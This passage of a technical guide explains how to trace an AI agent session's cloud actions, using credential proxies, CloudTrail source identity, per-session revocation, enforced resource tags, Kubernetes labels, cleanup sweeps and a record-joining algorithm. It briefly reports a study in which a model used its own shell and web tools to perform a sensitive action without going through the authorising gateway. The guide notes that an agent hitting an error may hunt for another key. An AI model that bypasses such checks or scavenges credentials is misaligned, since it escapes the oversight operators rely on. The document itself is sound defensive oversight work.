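2. `bench.py` reads the placeholder and sends it in the `Authorization` header.
3. The proxy identifies the sandbox from its connection and checks that S17 may use this key with this host.
4. The proxy swaps the placeholder for the real key and forwards the request.
5. The proxy logs the session, the key's name and any request ID in the provider's response.

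The script needs no changes. Requests to AWS contain a signature instead of the key itself, so the script signs them with a dummy key and the proxy re-signs them with the real one.

The contents of the provider's log depend on which real key the proxy uses. If the proxy signs with the temporary credential for S17, CloudTrail records the session, and the sandbox holds no secret that could leak. If it adds the shared `build-team` key, that key is safer, but the provider's log looks the same as before, so the proxy's own log is the only link to S17.

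Operators can put the same function in a sidecar, a helper container that runs next to the agent's container. In the platform that Benkovich and Valkov describe, each secret goes only to the helper containers that need it, never to the agent's container.

### What the 2026 papers built and tested

*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes nine agents in production at a healthcare technology company. An audit in March 2026 found that one agent's shell start-up file, `.bashrc`, exported 12 API keys, including keys for GitHub and AWS. Any process on that machine could read them. On two machines, every user could read a configuration file containing stored credentials, and a third machine had another exported AWS key.

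An automated audit agent corrected these four findings the same day by removing the keys from `.bashrc`. However, it saved backups of the files, so the keys were still on the machine if the backups stayed there. The paper doesn't mention replacing the keys. Deleting an exposed key from a file doesn't disable it, so operators should also cancel it with the provider. Four less serious findings, about scattered `.env` files on two of the machines, were still open.

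Maiti's remedy is a sidecar that receives the agent's requests on a local port, adds the key and forwards them. It can also limit how often the agent calls a service and how much it sends. The paper's abstract describes the sidecar as part of a deployed system, but its comparison of versions lists it only as part of a planned move to Kubernetes. All three generations of machines the company had used kept keys in `.bashrc` or `.env` files. So the audit is good evidence of how keys spread through a fleet of agents, but it doesn't test the sidecar.

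*aiAuthZ* describes a gateway that authorises tool calls and stores the secrets they need. The agent puts a named placeholder in the call, and the gateway replaces it with the real secret only after approving the call. Each call includes a session identifier and the gateway logs each decision, so an operator can trace the use of a secret to a session. This works only if the operator turns on an optional mode in which the gateway forwards calls itself. The gateway fills in placeholders only in tool calls, not in requests that a script sends, so S17's agent would have to order its machines through a tool.

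The paper's experiments don't measure this broker, but one shows why it is needed. In tests with two agent runtimes whose own shell, file and web tools were still switched on, the model used those tools to carry out the sensitive action and never contacted the gateway. With a broker, such tools would have no key to use, as long as nobody had left one in the sandbox.

The most direct test of key isolation comes from Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*. They ran code in the sandbox of a vault product made by their own company, Corvic AI, and decided in advance what each of 16 checks should find. All 16 came out as expected:

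- A request to GitHub succeeded as a logged-in user, although the code had no key.
- Searches of 20 environment variables, 12 common file locations and the code's own request headers found no key.
- Three public services that send back whatever they receive showed that the vault had not added the key to requests for other hosts.
- Requests to the addresses where Amazon's and Google's machines obtain credentials timed out after six seconds.

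The successful GitHub request matters because a sandbox with no network access would have passed the other checks. The test is small, though, and Kenney and colleagues didn't try redirects or a compromised destination. They also didn't verify that the vault's audit log is complete. This gap matters most for lineage because GitHub's log would list the same account for every session that used the connection, so the vault's log would be the only way to tell those sessions apart.

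An economic data service rejected a request because it required its key in the web address, but someone had configured the vault to send it in a header. No key leaked, but operators are likely to see similar failures. An agent that gets such an error may look for another key, so operators should test each connection before a session needs it.

### Calls that still lack the session

After a platform switches to session credentials, some calls will still reach the provider under another identity. Each kind has its own pattern in CloudTrail:

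| Origin of the call | What the entry contains | How to trace it to S17 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw key in a file or variable | `IAMUser`, no source identity | Match the request in the proxy's log |
| Metadata service of the sandbox's host | `AssumedRole`, `ec2RoleDelivery`, the host's ID | Match the request in the proxy's log |
| Program on a machine that S17 created | `AssumedRole`, `ec2RoleDelivery`, the new machine's ID | Find the `RunInstances` entry for that machine |
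| AWS service acting later | `invokedBy` or `inScopeOf`, usually no source identity | Find the entry that set up the service's task |

Issuing a credential for S17 changes nothing if `bench.py` still finds a working key in `/work/cloud.key`. Keys can also be in the environment. Benkovich and Valkov note that kagent, another platform for running agents, passes model credentials to containers as environment variables. Downloaded code can contain keys too. Kenney and colleagues report that the security company GitGuardian counted 23.8 million hard-coded secrets in public GitHub commits from 2024, though many of these may no longer work.

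An administrator can search a running sandbox for long-lived AWS keys with one command, which prints the names of files and not the keys:

```bash
sudo grep -rlsE 'AKIA[A-Z0-9]{16}' /work /home /root /etc /proc/[0-9]*/environ
```

This finds only keys in the AWS format that are present during the search. CloudTrail reveals the ones that sessions have used. If the logs are in a database table, this query lists every long-lived identity that made calls from the sandboxes' public address:

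```sql
SELECT useridentity.username, useridentity.accesskeyid,
       count(*) AS calls, max(eventtime) AS last_used
FROM cloudtrail_logs
WHERE useridentity.type IN ('IAMUser', 'Root')
  AND sourceipaddress = '203.0.113.64'
GROUP BY 1, 2;
```

An operator who finds a long-lived key can deactivate it for a week before deleting it, since deactivation is easy to reverse if something important stops working. On Google Cloud, the `serviceAccountKeyName` field in an audit entry shows that a long-lived key was used.

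In an AWS account that only agents use, a policy can also reject orders that lack a session:

```json
{ "Effect": "Deny", "Action": "ec2:RunInstances", "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {"Null": {"aws:SourceIdentity": "true"}} }
```

A request signed with a raw key has no source identity. A rule that rejects requests to start machines without one would therefore give `bench.py` an error instead of letting it start three machines that nobody can trace. The rule would also block people and other programs that start machines without a source identity, so it doesn't suit a shared account.

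Cloud machines can get credentials for their own role from a metadata service at a fixed local address, usually 169.254.169.254. AWS's libraries try this service automatically when they find no other credentials. If a sandbox can reach its host's metadata service, a script may therefore use the host's role without containing any key, and every sandbox on that host gets the same identity. In CloudTrail, the `ec2RoleDelivery` field identifies these credentials, and its value, `1.0` or `2.0`, gives the version of the metadata service.

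The platform should block this address in every sandbox and test the block, as Kenney and colleagues did. Exceptions to the block need care. For example, Maiti's network rules let security audit agents reach Google's metadata service, so those agents could act under their machine's identity.

A machine that S17 creates also has a metadata service. If the machine starts with a role, its programs can call AWS for as long as it runs, and the log entries for those calls contain the machine's ID but not S17's. The `RunInstances` entry links the two IDs. AWS policies can also check that the machine's credential is being used from the network and address that received it, which limits the damage if a program copies the credential elsewhere.

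**Services that accept only fixed keys.** Many smaller services issue one permanent key per customer and have no equivalent of a role. If the service allows several keys, the platform can create one for each session and delete it afterwards. Otherwise, a proxy should add the key to each request and log its use. An investigator can match the proxy's log to the service's by request ID, or by time if there is no ID.

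**Calls that a cloud service makes later.** Suppose S17 creates a cloud function that starts a machine every night. AWS runs the function under the function's own role, so the nightly `RunInstances` entry has no source identity. This problem and its solution resemble those of the 03:00 cron job. The `inScopeOf` field can identify the function that received the credentials, and the entry for the function's creation contains S17.

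Some indirect calls keep their origin. In what AWS calls a forward access session, a service acts immediately with the caller's own credentials, and the request still has the caller's identity and a list of the services it passed through. The caller's identity is lost when the service uses its own role. The marks for AWS's MCP servers have the same weakness, because a function that an agent starts through such a server makes its own calls separately. Operators can limit this problem by restricting which roles a session may hand to other services.

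### Revoking one session's access

An operator may have to cut off S17 while 50 other sessions are using `agent-bench`. AWS recommends revoking access by `principalId` or source identity in such cases. Deleting the role or removing its permissions would stop the other 50 sessions too.

1. Tell the issuing service to refuse new credentials for S17. Otherwise the session can simply renew.
2. Attach a policy to the role that denies every action to S17:

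```bash
aws iam put-role-policy --role-name agent-bench \
  --policy-name revoke-S17 --policy-document '{
    "Version": "2012-10-17",
    "Statement": [{
      "Effect": "Deny", "Action": "*", "Resource": "*",
      "Condition": {"StringEquals": {"aws:SourceIdentity": "S17"}}
    }]}'
```

3. Attach the same policy to any other role that S17 could have assumed. An organisation-wide policy can cover them all at once.
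4. Watch CloudTrail until S17's calls start to fail with an access error.
5. Delete the policy after S17's last credential has expired.

AWS checks permissions on every request, so the policy also affects credentials already issued. According to AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials*, the change can take a few minutes to take effect. The page also advises adding a deny rule to any resource, such as a storage area, whose own policy grants the session access. The source identity is a better condition than the session name, because the holder of a session can choose a new name when assuming another role.

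The "Revoke active sessions" button in the AWS console is quicker. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* warns that it denies access to everyone who assumed the role before the button was clicked or within about 30 seconds afterwards. In this example it would interrupt all 51 sessions, which may be right if the operator doesn't know which session is responsible.

None of this works on a raw key, because the button relies on the time when AWS issued a temporary credential, and a long-lived key has no such time. The operator can only disable the `build-team` key, which cuts off both developers and every session that uses it. If a proxy holds the keys, the operator can remove S17's permission there, and S17's next request fails even if the key behind it is shared.

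Revocation stops new calls, but the three machines that S17 ordered keep running. If they have their own roles, their programs can keep calling AWS, because the deny policy applies only to requests with S17's source identity.

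## Labelling the machines and jobs a session starts

Revoking S17's credential leaves its three machines running. The provider's log still links each one to the `RunInstances` call that created it, and so to S17. But the log lists past calls, not the machines that exist now, so an operator would have to look up each machine in the account separately. A tag records the session on the machine itself. On AWS, a tag is a key with an optional value, such as `session=S17`, and one search returns every machine that has it.

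| Who supplies the tag | How it works | Result for the original `bench.py` |
|---|---|---|
| The program | It includes the tag in its order | Three untagged machines |
| The program, under a policy | The provider refuses orders without the right tag | An error and no machines |
| The provider or platform | It derives the tag from the caller's identity | Three tagged machines |

AWS doesn't assign ordinary tags automatically, according to its *Tag your Amazon EC2 resources*, so the first method depends entirely on the script. The other two methods prevent untagged machines from being created, whatever the script does.

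A policy still stops the agent's work until the script includes the tag. The error may read only "You are not authorized to perform this operation", so the operator should state the tag requirement in the agent's instructions.

### A policy that ties the tag to the credential

The policy needs a trusted value to compare with the tag. The issuing service can supply one by adding `Key=session,Value=S17` to the tags in its AssumeRole request. Policies can then refer to the value as `aws:PrincipalTag/session`. The credential's tag expires with the credential, but the machine's tag remains.

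This policy for the `agent-bench` role allows an order only if the two values match:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    { "Sid": "UseExistingParts",
      "Action": "ec2:RunInstances", "Effect": "Allow",
      "Resource": ["arn:aws:ec2:*:*:key-pair/*", "arn:aws:ec2:*:*:security-group/*",
                   "arn:aws:ec2:*:*:subnet/*", "arn:aws:ec2:*::snapshot/*",
                   "arn:aws:ec2:*::image/*"] },
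    { "Sid": "CreateWithOwnSessionOnly",
      "Action": "ec2:RunInstances", "Effect": "Allow",
      "Resource": ["arn:aws:ec2:*:*:instance/*", "arn:aws:ec2:*:*:volume/*",
                   "arn:aws:ec2:*:*:network-interface/*"],
      "Condition": {"StringEquals":
        {"aws:RequestTag/session": "${aws:PrincipalTag/session}"}} },
    { "Sid": "TagAtLaunchOnly",
      "Action": "ec2:CreateTags", "Effect": "Allow",
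      "Resource": "arn:aws:ec2:*:*:*/*",
      "Condition": {"StringEquals": {"ec2:CreateAction": "RunInstances"}} }
  ]
}
```

An order that satisfies it tags the machine, its disk and its network interface separately:

```bash
T='Tags=[{Key=session,Value=S17}]'
aws ec2 run-instances --image-id ami-0abcdef1234567890 --instance-type c7i.2xlarge \
  --tag-specifications "ResourceType=instance,$T" "ResourceType=volume,$T" \
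                       "ResourceType=network-interface,$T"
```

| Request from S17 | Result |
|---|---|
| Machine, disk and interface tagged `S17` | Allowed |
| No tags | Refused |
| Only the machine tagged | Refused, because the disk and interface lack the tag |
| Everything tagged `S18` | Refused |
| Changing the tag after launch | Refused |

The condition that requires tags has to be on `RunInstances`, because a rule on `CreateTags` alone would let untagged requests through. AWS's *Grant permission to tag Amazon EC2 resources during creation* explains that AWS checks the `CreateTags` permission only when a request contains tags. If AWS can't apply the tags, it cancels the whole request.

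Small mistakes can disable such a policy. AWS's *How do I use IAM policy tags* gives an example that lists network interfaces in both the unrestricted and the restricted statement. One matching "Allow" is enough, so the policy permits untagged interfaces. deGraaf (2023), in *Introduction to AWS Attribute-Based Access Control*, also found official examples that omit the condition that stops a caller from taking over existing resources by retagging them. He warns against wildcards in `ec2:CreateAction`, because AWS counts `CreateTags` as a creating action. A wildcard that matches it would let S17 change its machines' labels later. An operator should therefore run all five requests in the table against a test account.

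This policy also fails if any other policy on the role allows `RunInstances` without a condition. In an account that only agents use, a service control policy (a rule an organisation sets for whole accounts) can deny untagged requests whatever the role allows, but it can also break legitimate tools. AWS's *Example SCPs for tagging resources* warns that its sample rule stops CloudFormation, AWS's deployment service, from creating secrets, because CloudFormation tags a secret in a separate step after creating it.

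An AWS tag policy can prevent changes to a tag on an existing machine, but AWS notes that it doesn't prevent someone from launching a machine with the wrong tag or no tag. A newer check, described in AWS's *Enforce "Required tag key" with IaC*, can block deployments that lack a required tag, but it runs only in the deployment tools CloudFormation, Terraform and Pulumi. `bench.py` calls the API directly, so the check doesn't apply to it.

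### Tags that come from the caller's identity

AWS can add one tag by itself, `aws:createdBy`, once an administrator turns it on. The tag contains the caller's type, key ID and name, and nobody can edit or delete it. For S17's machines, the value would be something like `AssumedRole:ASIAIOSFODNN7EXAMPLE:S17`.

The tag appears only in billing tools, so an operator can use it to check the bill later but not to search for running machines. AWS applies it in 14 regions on a best-effort basis and derives it from CloudTrail, so a problem with CloudTrail can leave gaps in the tagging.

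Oracle's cloud has a more useful version, in which an administrator sets a default tag on a compartment (a container for resources) with the value `${iam.principal.name}`. When a caller creates a resource there, Oracle replaces the value with the caller's name. Oracle's *Managing Tag Defaults* says that callers can override the value only if they have permission to use the tag's namespace, the group of keys it belongs to.

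Oracle also sets up a `CreatedBy` tag automatically for customers who joined after 17 December 2019, but according to Oracle's *Understanding Automatic Tag Defaults*, callers need that same namespace permission, so an agent could override the tag. An operator should create a separate tag in a namespace that agents can't use. Each session also needs its own identity, or the tag will have the same value for every session.

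On Azure, a policy can copy a missing tag from the resource group, a container for related resources. If each session has its own group, an untagged machine gets the right label. But the policy in Microsoft's example leaves an existing tag alone even if it differs from the group's, so if a script supplies `S18`, that tag stays unless another policy rejects the request. Alibaba Cloud also adds creator tags automatically, but only to supported resource types, according to its *Overview of createdby tags*.

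Platforms can get the same result on any provider by giving the agent a tool that creates machines. The tool runs outside the sandbox, adds the session label and sends the request to the provider. The sandbox's credential has no permission to create machines.

### What S17's machines pass on

Suppose `bench.py` runs in an account without the policy and tags only the machines. Each of its three orders creates a machine (AWS calls this an instance), a disk and a network interface, so only three of the nine items have the tag.

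The machines then create more resources:

1. A program on machine 1 reserves a fixed public address and sends a job to a queue.
2. A program on machine 2 saves a snapshot, a copy of its disk.
3. A program on machine 3 creates an Auto Scaling group, which adds and removes machines as demand changes. The group starts four copies.

| Resource | Does it get `session=S17`? | Other link to S17 |
|---|---|---|
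| 3 original machines | Yes | `RunInstances` entry |
| Their 3 disks and 3 network interfaces | Only if the order tags each type | Attachment to the machine, while it lasts |
| Fixed address | Only if the call that reserves it adds the tag | The calling machine's ID in the log |
| Snapshot | Only if the call that creates it adds the tag | ID of the original disk |
| Queued job | Only if the call that submits it adds the tag | The calling machine's ID in the log |
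| 4 autoscaled machines | If the group has the tag and passes it on | Name of the group |
| Their 4 disks | Only if the launch template tags disks | Attachment to the machine, while it lasts |

AWS's *Tag Auto Scaling groups and instances* says that a group's tags don't reach disks, so the launch template (a saved set of options for starting machines) has to include tags for them. AWS also puts an `aws:autoscaling:groupName` tag on every machine in the group. Users can't edit this tag, so it provides a second record of where the machine came from. AWS removes the tag when someone detaches the machine from the group.

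Groups can also create wrong labels. If someone attaches an existing machine to a group, the group's tags overwrite any with the same key, so a machine from S18 that joined S17's group would be labelled as S17's. According to AWS's *Tag your Auto Scaling groups*, correcting the group's tag affects only machines launched afterwards.

Other managed services have their own rules for passing on tags. In CloudFormation, tags on a machine don't extend to its disks, according to AWS's *How do I create Amazon EC2 instances through CloudFormation*. Elastic Beanstalk, which runs web applications, can pass tags to disks and network interfaces through a launch template, but this option is off by default, according to AWS's *Tag propagation to launch templates*.

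The policy on `agent-bench` doesn't check the group's launches, because AWS makes them under its own role. An operator who lets sessions create groups should put the same condition on the call that creates a group and require a template that tags disks.

Programs on the three machines use the machines' role, which has no session tag. If that role has the same policy, AWS refuses their requests because the role has no tag value to match. When a task needs machines that can start others, the issuing service can give those machines a credential for S17.

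### Kubernetes labels and owner references

The Kubernetes counterpart of a tag is a label. Suppose S17 runs its benchmark as a Kubernetes Job, an object that starts one or more pods and tracks them until they finish:

```yaml
apiVersion: batch/v1
kind: Job
metadata:
  name: bench
  labels: {session: S17}            # on the Job only
spec:
  activeDeadlineSeconds: 3600       # stop after an hour
  ttlSecondsAfterFinished: 600      # delete ten minutes after it ends
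  template:
    metadata:
      labels: {session: S17}        # on every pod the Job starts
    spec:
      restartPolicy: Never
      containers:
      - {name: bench, image: registry.example/bench}
```

Kubernetes copies the label under `template` to each pod, including replacements for failed ones. It doesn't copy the label at the top.

Suppose the program in the pod calls the Kubernetes API to create another Job, `plot`. The API server stores the request unchanged, so `plot` and its pods have a session label only if the program wrote one.

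Owner references separately record what started a pod or Job. When a Job starts a pod, Kubernetes writes the Job's name and unique ID into the pod's `ownerReferences` field, even if the template has no labels. If a CronJob (a scheduled Job) started the Job, the Job has an owner reference to the CronJob. Kubernetes' *Owners and Dependents* distinguishes these references from labels, which other objects use to select pods. Deleting an owner normally deletes its dependents.

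The references connect `plot` to its own pods but not to `bench`. The pod that requested `plot` created it but doesn't own it, so Kubernetes doesn't write a reference between them. If the cluster's audit log is turned on, it can supply the missing connection, because it records the identity that made each request.

The API server can also add the missing label. An administrator gives each session its own service account, the identity that pods use with the API. The administrator then writes a mutating admission policy, which changes objects before the server stores them. The policy can read the session from the caller's name and overwrite any label the program supplied. Kubernetes' *Mutating Admission Policy* lists these policies as stable in version 1.36.

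The policy must write the label into the Job's pod template as well as the Job itself. Kubernetes' Job controller sends the requests to create the pods, so the policy can't identify session S17 from the caller.

Podala Narasimha uses the related validating policies, which refuse requests instead of changing them. The sample policy applies only to agents' service accounts and stops those accounts from deleting workloads or scaling them to zero. The API server enforces the policy even if an agent bypasses the gateway and calls the API directly with a stolen token. A rule requiring the right session label would also apply to these direct calls. The sample sandbox also contains no token, so code inside it has no credential for the Kubernetes API.

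### Slurm, an older working example

Universities and laboratories have had to attribute work on shared machines for decades. Many of their computing clusters use Slurm, a scheduler that assigns machines to users' jobs. Its design shows how much work can be traced by job number when the platform attaches the number instead of the program.

When a user submits a script with `sbatch`, Slurm gives the job a number, such as 88213. On every machine assigned to the job, Slurm creates a cgroup for it and starts the job's processes inside. When the job ends or reaches its time limit, Slurm kills any processes left in the cgroup, including background ones. Slurm also has an older tracking method, based on parent process IDs, that can lose track of background processes.

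Users can start work outside the scheduler by logging in to a compute machine through SSH. The login program, not Slurm, starts their processes, so these would normally be missing from the job's record. Slurm's login module, `pam_slurm_adopt`, closes this gap:

1. The module checks whether the user has a job running on that machine. If not, it can refuse the login.
2. If the user has one job there, the module moves the login session into that job's cgroup.
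3. If the user has several, the module tries to find the job from which the connection came. If it can't, it picks the newest by default.
4. Slurm counts the processor time under a part of the job named `extern`, and kills the processes when the job ends.

The choice in step 3 can produce a wrong link. Another login module, `pam_systemd`, can also move the session into a different cgroup afterwards, so Slurm's documentation tells administrators to disable it.

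An agent's job number still has to be linked to a session. The script could add `--comment=S17`, but a script may omit it. `sbatch` also passes the caller's environment to the job by default, so the session variable usually reaches the job, though it has the same weaknesses as any inherited variable. Running each session under its own user account is a stronger method. Slurm records the user of every job, including jobs that other jobs submit, so an administrator can cancel all of S17's jobs with `scancel --user=agent-s17`.

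### Finding and removing what sessions leave behind

The platform should regularly compare the resources that exist with the sessions that are open. Every 15 minutes is often enough for machines billed by the hour:

1. List all machines, disks, snapshots and addresses in every region, with their tags. Use each service's own listing call. AWS's cross-service tag search leaves out resources that have never had a tag.
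2. Read the platform's table of sessions. Doing this after step 1 means that a session opened during the listing isn't mistaken for an unknown one.
3. Match each resource's tag to the table.
4. Act on the result, as below.
5. Save the whole list. AWS deletes a resource's tags along with the resource, so this copy may be the only later record of them.

| Tag | Session | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Open | Leave the resource alone |
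| Present | Closed, within the grace period | Wait |
| Present | Closed, past the grace period | Treat as orphaned: stop it, then delete it |
| Present | Not in the table | Find the creation entry and correct the tag |
| Missing | Unknown | Find the creation entry, or ask the account's owner |

Stopping a machine before deleting it leaves time to correct a mistake, although its disk continues to cost money. AWS doesn't accept a tag as the target of a deletion, so the routine has to collect the machines' IDs first:

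```bash
aws ec2 describe-instances --filters "Name=tag:session,Values=S17" \
  "Name=instance-state-name,Values=pending,running" \
  --query "Reservations[].Instances[].InstanceId" --output text
```

An orphan is safe to delete only if its tag is correct. Before deleting one, the routine can compare the tag with the source identity in the creation entry. If they differ, someone or something has changed the tag, and a person should decide whether to delete the orphan.

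**Resources without usable tags.** In 2023, deGraaf listed two major AWS services, DynamoDB and Route 53, whose permissions couldn't depend on tags, though AWS has been adding support. Other services let users tag a resource but don't let a policy require the tag. In these cases, the platform can put the session ID in the resource's name or rely on the entry recording its creation. Using a separate account for each group of sessions also narrows the search. For new systems, deGraaf considers separate accounts safer and easier than complex tag rules.

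**Expiry times.** A sweep finds a leftover machine only after the session closes. An expiry time also covers sessions that never close properly, such as when the harness crashes. AWS's machine service doesn't interpret tags, so `expires=18:00` does nothing unless the platform acts on it. The platform should keep the time in its own table, where the agent's code can't change it.

On the platform that Benkovich and Valkov describe, an active agent renews its five-minute idle limit by sending a signal every 10 seconds. When the platform stops an idle pod, it keeps the pod's disk so that the conversation can continue. Disks therefore need their own, later expiry time.

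### From machine-hours to a charge per session

Tags also make it possible to check against the bill, which lists everything the provider charged for, whether or not anyone recorded it. Suppose every machine in an agents-only account costs $0.40 an hour (an invented price) and the day's bill shows 54 machine-hours. S17's three machines ran for 11 hours before a sweep stopped them.

| Tag | Machine-hours | Charge |
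|---|---|---|
| `S17` | 3 × 11 = 33 | $13.20 |
| `S18` | 2 × 4 = 8 | $3.20 |
| `S19` | 1 × 6 = 6 | $2.40 |
| None | 54 − 47 = 7 | $2.80 |
| Total | 54 | $21.60 |

The unexplained remainder is $2.80, or 13% of the bill. It could come from one unlabelled machine that ran for seven hours or seven that ran for one hour each, and the machine IDs in the detailed bill show which. A remainder of zero would mean that every machine had a label, but some labels could still be wrong.

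Even careful tagging leaves some items in the remainder. For example, AWS leaves tagged fixed addresses out of its cost allocation report. Calls to AI models through Amazon Bedrock create no machine to tag, but AWS's *Using IAM principal for cost allocation* describes an optional column that shows who made each call. For S17, the entry would end in `assumed-role/agent-bench/S17`. AWS advises against using session IDs as cost tag values on these callers, so the role session name is a better place for the ID.

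Billing data arrives too late to stop a forgotten machine. An administrator has to activate a tag key before it appears in AWS's cost reports. For tags on callers, a new key can take up to 24 hours to become available for activation and up to another 24 hours to activate. At the prices above, three machines left running for those 48 hours would cost $57.60. The platform should therefore calculate each session's charge from its own list of running machines, then check the bill a few days later for machines missing from that list.

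## Joining the records and testing what they cover

An investigator can find an unlabelled machine on the bill, but not the command that created it. To find the command, the investigator has to combine the harness's spans, the process record, the proxy's log, the cloud provider's log and the resource tags into one graph. Each node is a session, tool call, process, file, request or machine, and each link points from a node to its cause.

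### Join keys

Many links need only a lookup, because both records contain the same identifier:

| Link | Key | Where the key appears |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call to process | Cgroup ID, paired with the span ID | Wrapper's log and process events |
| Process to parent process | Machine, boot ID, process ID and start time | Process events |
| File to the process that wrote it | File label or inode | Label tool or audit log |
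| Request to process | Socket cookie | Kernel interceptor's log |
| Request to sandbox | Private address and time | Proxy's log and the platform's address table |
| Cloud call to request | Provider's request ID | Cloud log and the response that the proxy saw |
| Cloud call to session | Source identity | Cloud log |
| Machine to cloud call | Machine ID | Resource list and cloud log |
| Machine to session | `session` tag | Resource list |

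The tag on S17's first machine identifies the session directly. An investigator can also use the machine's ID to find the order in the cloud log, then follow the request ID to the proxy's log, and from there find the tool call. This takes more work, but it identifies the command and checks the tag independently.

*Structurally Close, Temporally Distant* (2026), a study of security exposure in long agent runs, also classifies links by the evidence for them. Some links show only that one event came after another. Others connect a tool result that returned an identifier to a later call containing that exact identifier.

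### Which evidence to trust

Where the records share no identifier, the investigator has to use weaker evidence. This table runs from the strongest kind to the weakest:

| Evidence | Example from S17 | How it can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Label set from outside | Cgroup, source identity or enforced tag | The platform gave the label to the wrong session |
| Inherited variable | `CLAUDE_CODE_SESSION_ID` in `upload.py` | A program copied the variable or kept an old one |
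| Command match | `python3 bench.py` in both the span and the process record | Another session ran the same command |
| Time match | A request during the tool call | Everything else running at that moment fits too |

A header that the script writes itself belongs with inherited variables, because the agent's code controls both.

Another weakness of command matches is that some recorders can log the wrong arguments. In *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance*, Houssel, Levillain and colleagues (2026) found that 282 of 407 Linux system calls had at least one argument that a program could still change after a recorder had read it. They prefer recorders that attach to the kernel's security checks, where the kernel already has its own copy of the arguments.

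The algorithm below collects all four kinds of evidence and uses the strongest kind it finds to link the item to a session. If that evidence matches more than one session, the item stays unknown.

```python
METHODS = {                          # strongest evidence first
    "outside label": by_label,
    "inherited variable": by_variable,
    "command match": by_command,
    "time match": by_time,
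}

def link(item, records):
    evidence = {grade: find(item, records) for grade, find in METHODS.items()}
    found = [(grade, fits) for grade, fits in evidence.items() if fits]
    session, grade = None, "unknown"
    if found and len(found[0][1]) == 1:
        grade, (session,) = found[0]
    conflict = session is not None and any(session not in fits for _, fits in found)
    return {"item": item["id"], "session": session, "grade": grade,
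            "conflict": conflict, "evidence": evidence}
```

Each `by_` function returns the sessions that fit, along with the log entries that support them. For the request in which `bench.py` sent session S12's identifier, the result would be:

```
{"item": "request-8", "session": "S17", "grade": "outside label", "conflict": True,
 "evidence": {"outside label": {"S17": ["proxy-1093"]},
              "inherited variable": {"S12": ["proxy-1093"]},
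              "command match": {},
              "time match": {"S17": ["span-0093"]}}}
```

If someone later discovers that the platform's address table was wrong for an hour, they can use the stored evidence to find every link that relied on the table and recompute only those. *AgentTrails* (2026), which builds graphs from agents' logs, similarly distinguishes exact links from likely ones and from changes made by a language model.

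The rule for ties comes from *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026), a system that can link tool calls to processes by comparing commands. It considers processes that start within three seconds of the call, or less if the call ends or another begins sooner, and creates a link only if exactly one fits. Wong and Chen argue that a false link can do more harm than an admitted gap, because it can lead to one agent being blamed for what another did. They also give each finding the weakest grade among the links it depends on, so a chain of three outside labels and one time match gets the time match's grade.

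Leaving ties unknown doesn't prevent wrong links if the recorder missed the true process. When Wong and Chen removed the right process from a test record and left one other that matched, their rule could produce a confident but wrong link. The algorithm should therefore ignore command and time matches for any period in which a recorder lost events.

### Clocks, late records and duplicates

If the proxy's clock runs two seconds ahead of the harness's, requests from the last two seconds of a tool call appear to come after it. The platform can measure the difference with a test request. The sandbox notes when it sends the request (t1) and receives the reply (t4). The proxy notes, on its own clock, when the request arrives (t2) and the reply leaves (t3). The proxy's lead is then:

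`((t2 − t1) + (t3 − t4)) / 2`

If t1 to t4 are 0, 2,010, 2,030 and 40 milliseconds, the lead is (2,010 + 1,990) / 2 = 2,000 milliseconds. The formula is accurate only if messages take equally long in both directions.

Links based on identifiers don't need this correction. *Tracing and Metrics Design Patterns for Monitoring Cloud-native Applications* (2025) recommends including the parent's ID in each span, so that the order of spans doesn't depend on the clocks.

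Records also arrive with different delays. The proxy can write its line immediately, while Claude Code sends spans every five seconds and a cloud log may take minutes. A time match that looks unique at 16:12 may be one of several by 16:20. The platform should rerun the algorithm as records arrive and mark the graph as provisional until the slowest log is complete.

If the proxy forwarded an order for a machine but crashed before the reply came back, the machine may still exist. Zhang's runtime, Agent libOS, marks such an operation as unknown and doesn't blindly repeat it, because a missing reply isn't evidence that the operation failed.

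Log systems sometimes deliver an entry twice. To remove duplicates safely, the platform should compare the IDs that the recorder assigned when it wrote the entries, not the entries' contents. For example, `bench.py` sends three identical orders for machines, and merging entries that look alike would leave one order and hide two machines. Wong and Chen count events and log entries separately for each link. They count 17 separate openings of a file as 17 events, and 17 copies of one identified event as one event.

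### Scoring S17

Suppose S17 runs on a shared machine where cron runs outside the session's cgroup, and the operator adds one record at a time. An item counts as linked if outside labels connect it to S17. The last column gives the score at each step if the assumption fails.

| Record added | Newly linked | Score out of 76 | Assumption | Score if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness trace | Nothing | 0 | None | 0 |
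| Session cgroup and a recorder of process starts | 8 processes | 8 | The recorder catches processes that end quickly | 1 |
| File labels | 2 scheduled processes | 10 | The cron job still has S17's label at 03:00 | 8 |
| Proxy | 63 requests | 73 | The proxy decrypts traffic and can tell sessions apart | 10 |
| Enforced tags | 3 machines | 76 | S17 can order machines only with its own credential | 73 |

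The score of 1 at the second step is `upload.py`, the only process still in the cgroup's list after the tool call.

The proxy step can fail in two ways. If the proxy doesn't decrypt traffic, it logs a few connections instead of 63 requests. If it identifies clients only by the shared machine's address, it logs all 63 requests but can't link any of them to a session.

The last step needs a version of `bench.py` that uses S17's credential and tags its orders. If the script finds a working `build-team` key instead, the tag policy on S17's role doesn't apply, and three untagged machines start. The platform can still link them if the proxy saved the request IDs from the provider's responses, which would bring the score back to 76.

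A single total can be misleading because requests make up most of it. A score of 73 out of 76 (96%) can mean that all three machines, the items that keep costing money, are unlinked. Processes, requests and machines therefore need separate scores.

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) propose further distinctions in *Auditable Agents*, measuring how many actions appear in the record, how many of the required fields each entry contains, and how many actions have a complete chain of responsibility. A proxy that can't tell sessions apart would do well on the first measure and badly on the last.

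### Precision and recall

None of these scores shows whether the links are right. Suppose S17 and S18 share a sandbox and a network address, and S18 starts the same script just as `upload.py` begins to send. An investigator who has only timestamps assigns every request before 16:12:00 to S17 and every later one to S18. Hidden markers in the requests reveal the true senders:

| | Assigned to S17 | Assigned to S18 | Total |
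|---|---|---|---|
| Sent by S17 | 56 | 7 | 63 |
| Sent by S18 | 14 | 49 | 63 |
| Total | 70 | 56 | 126 |

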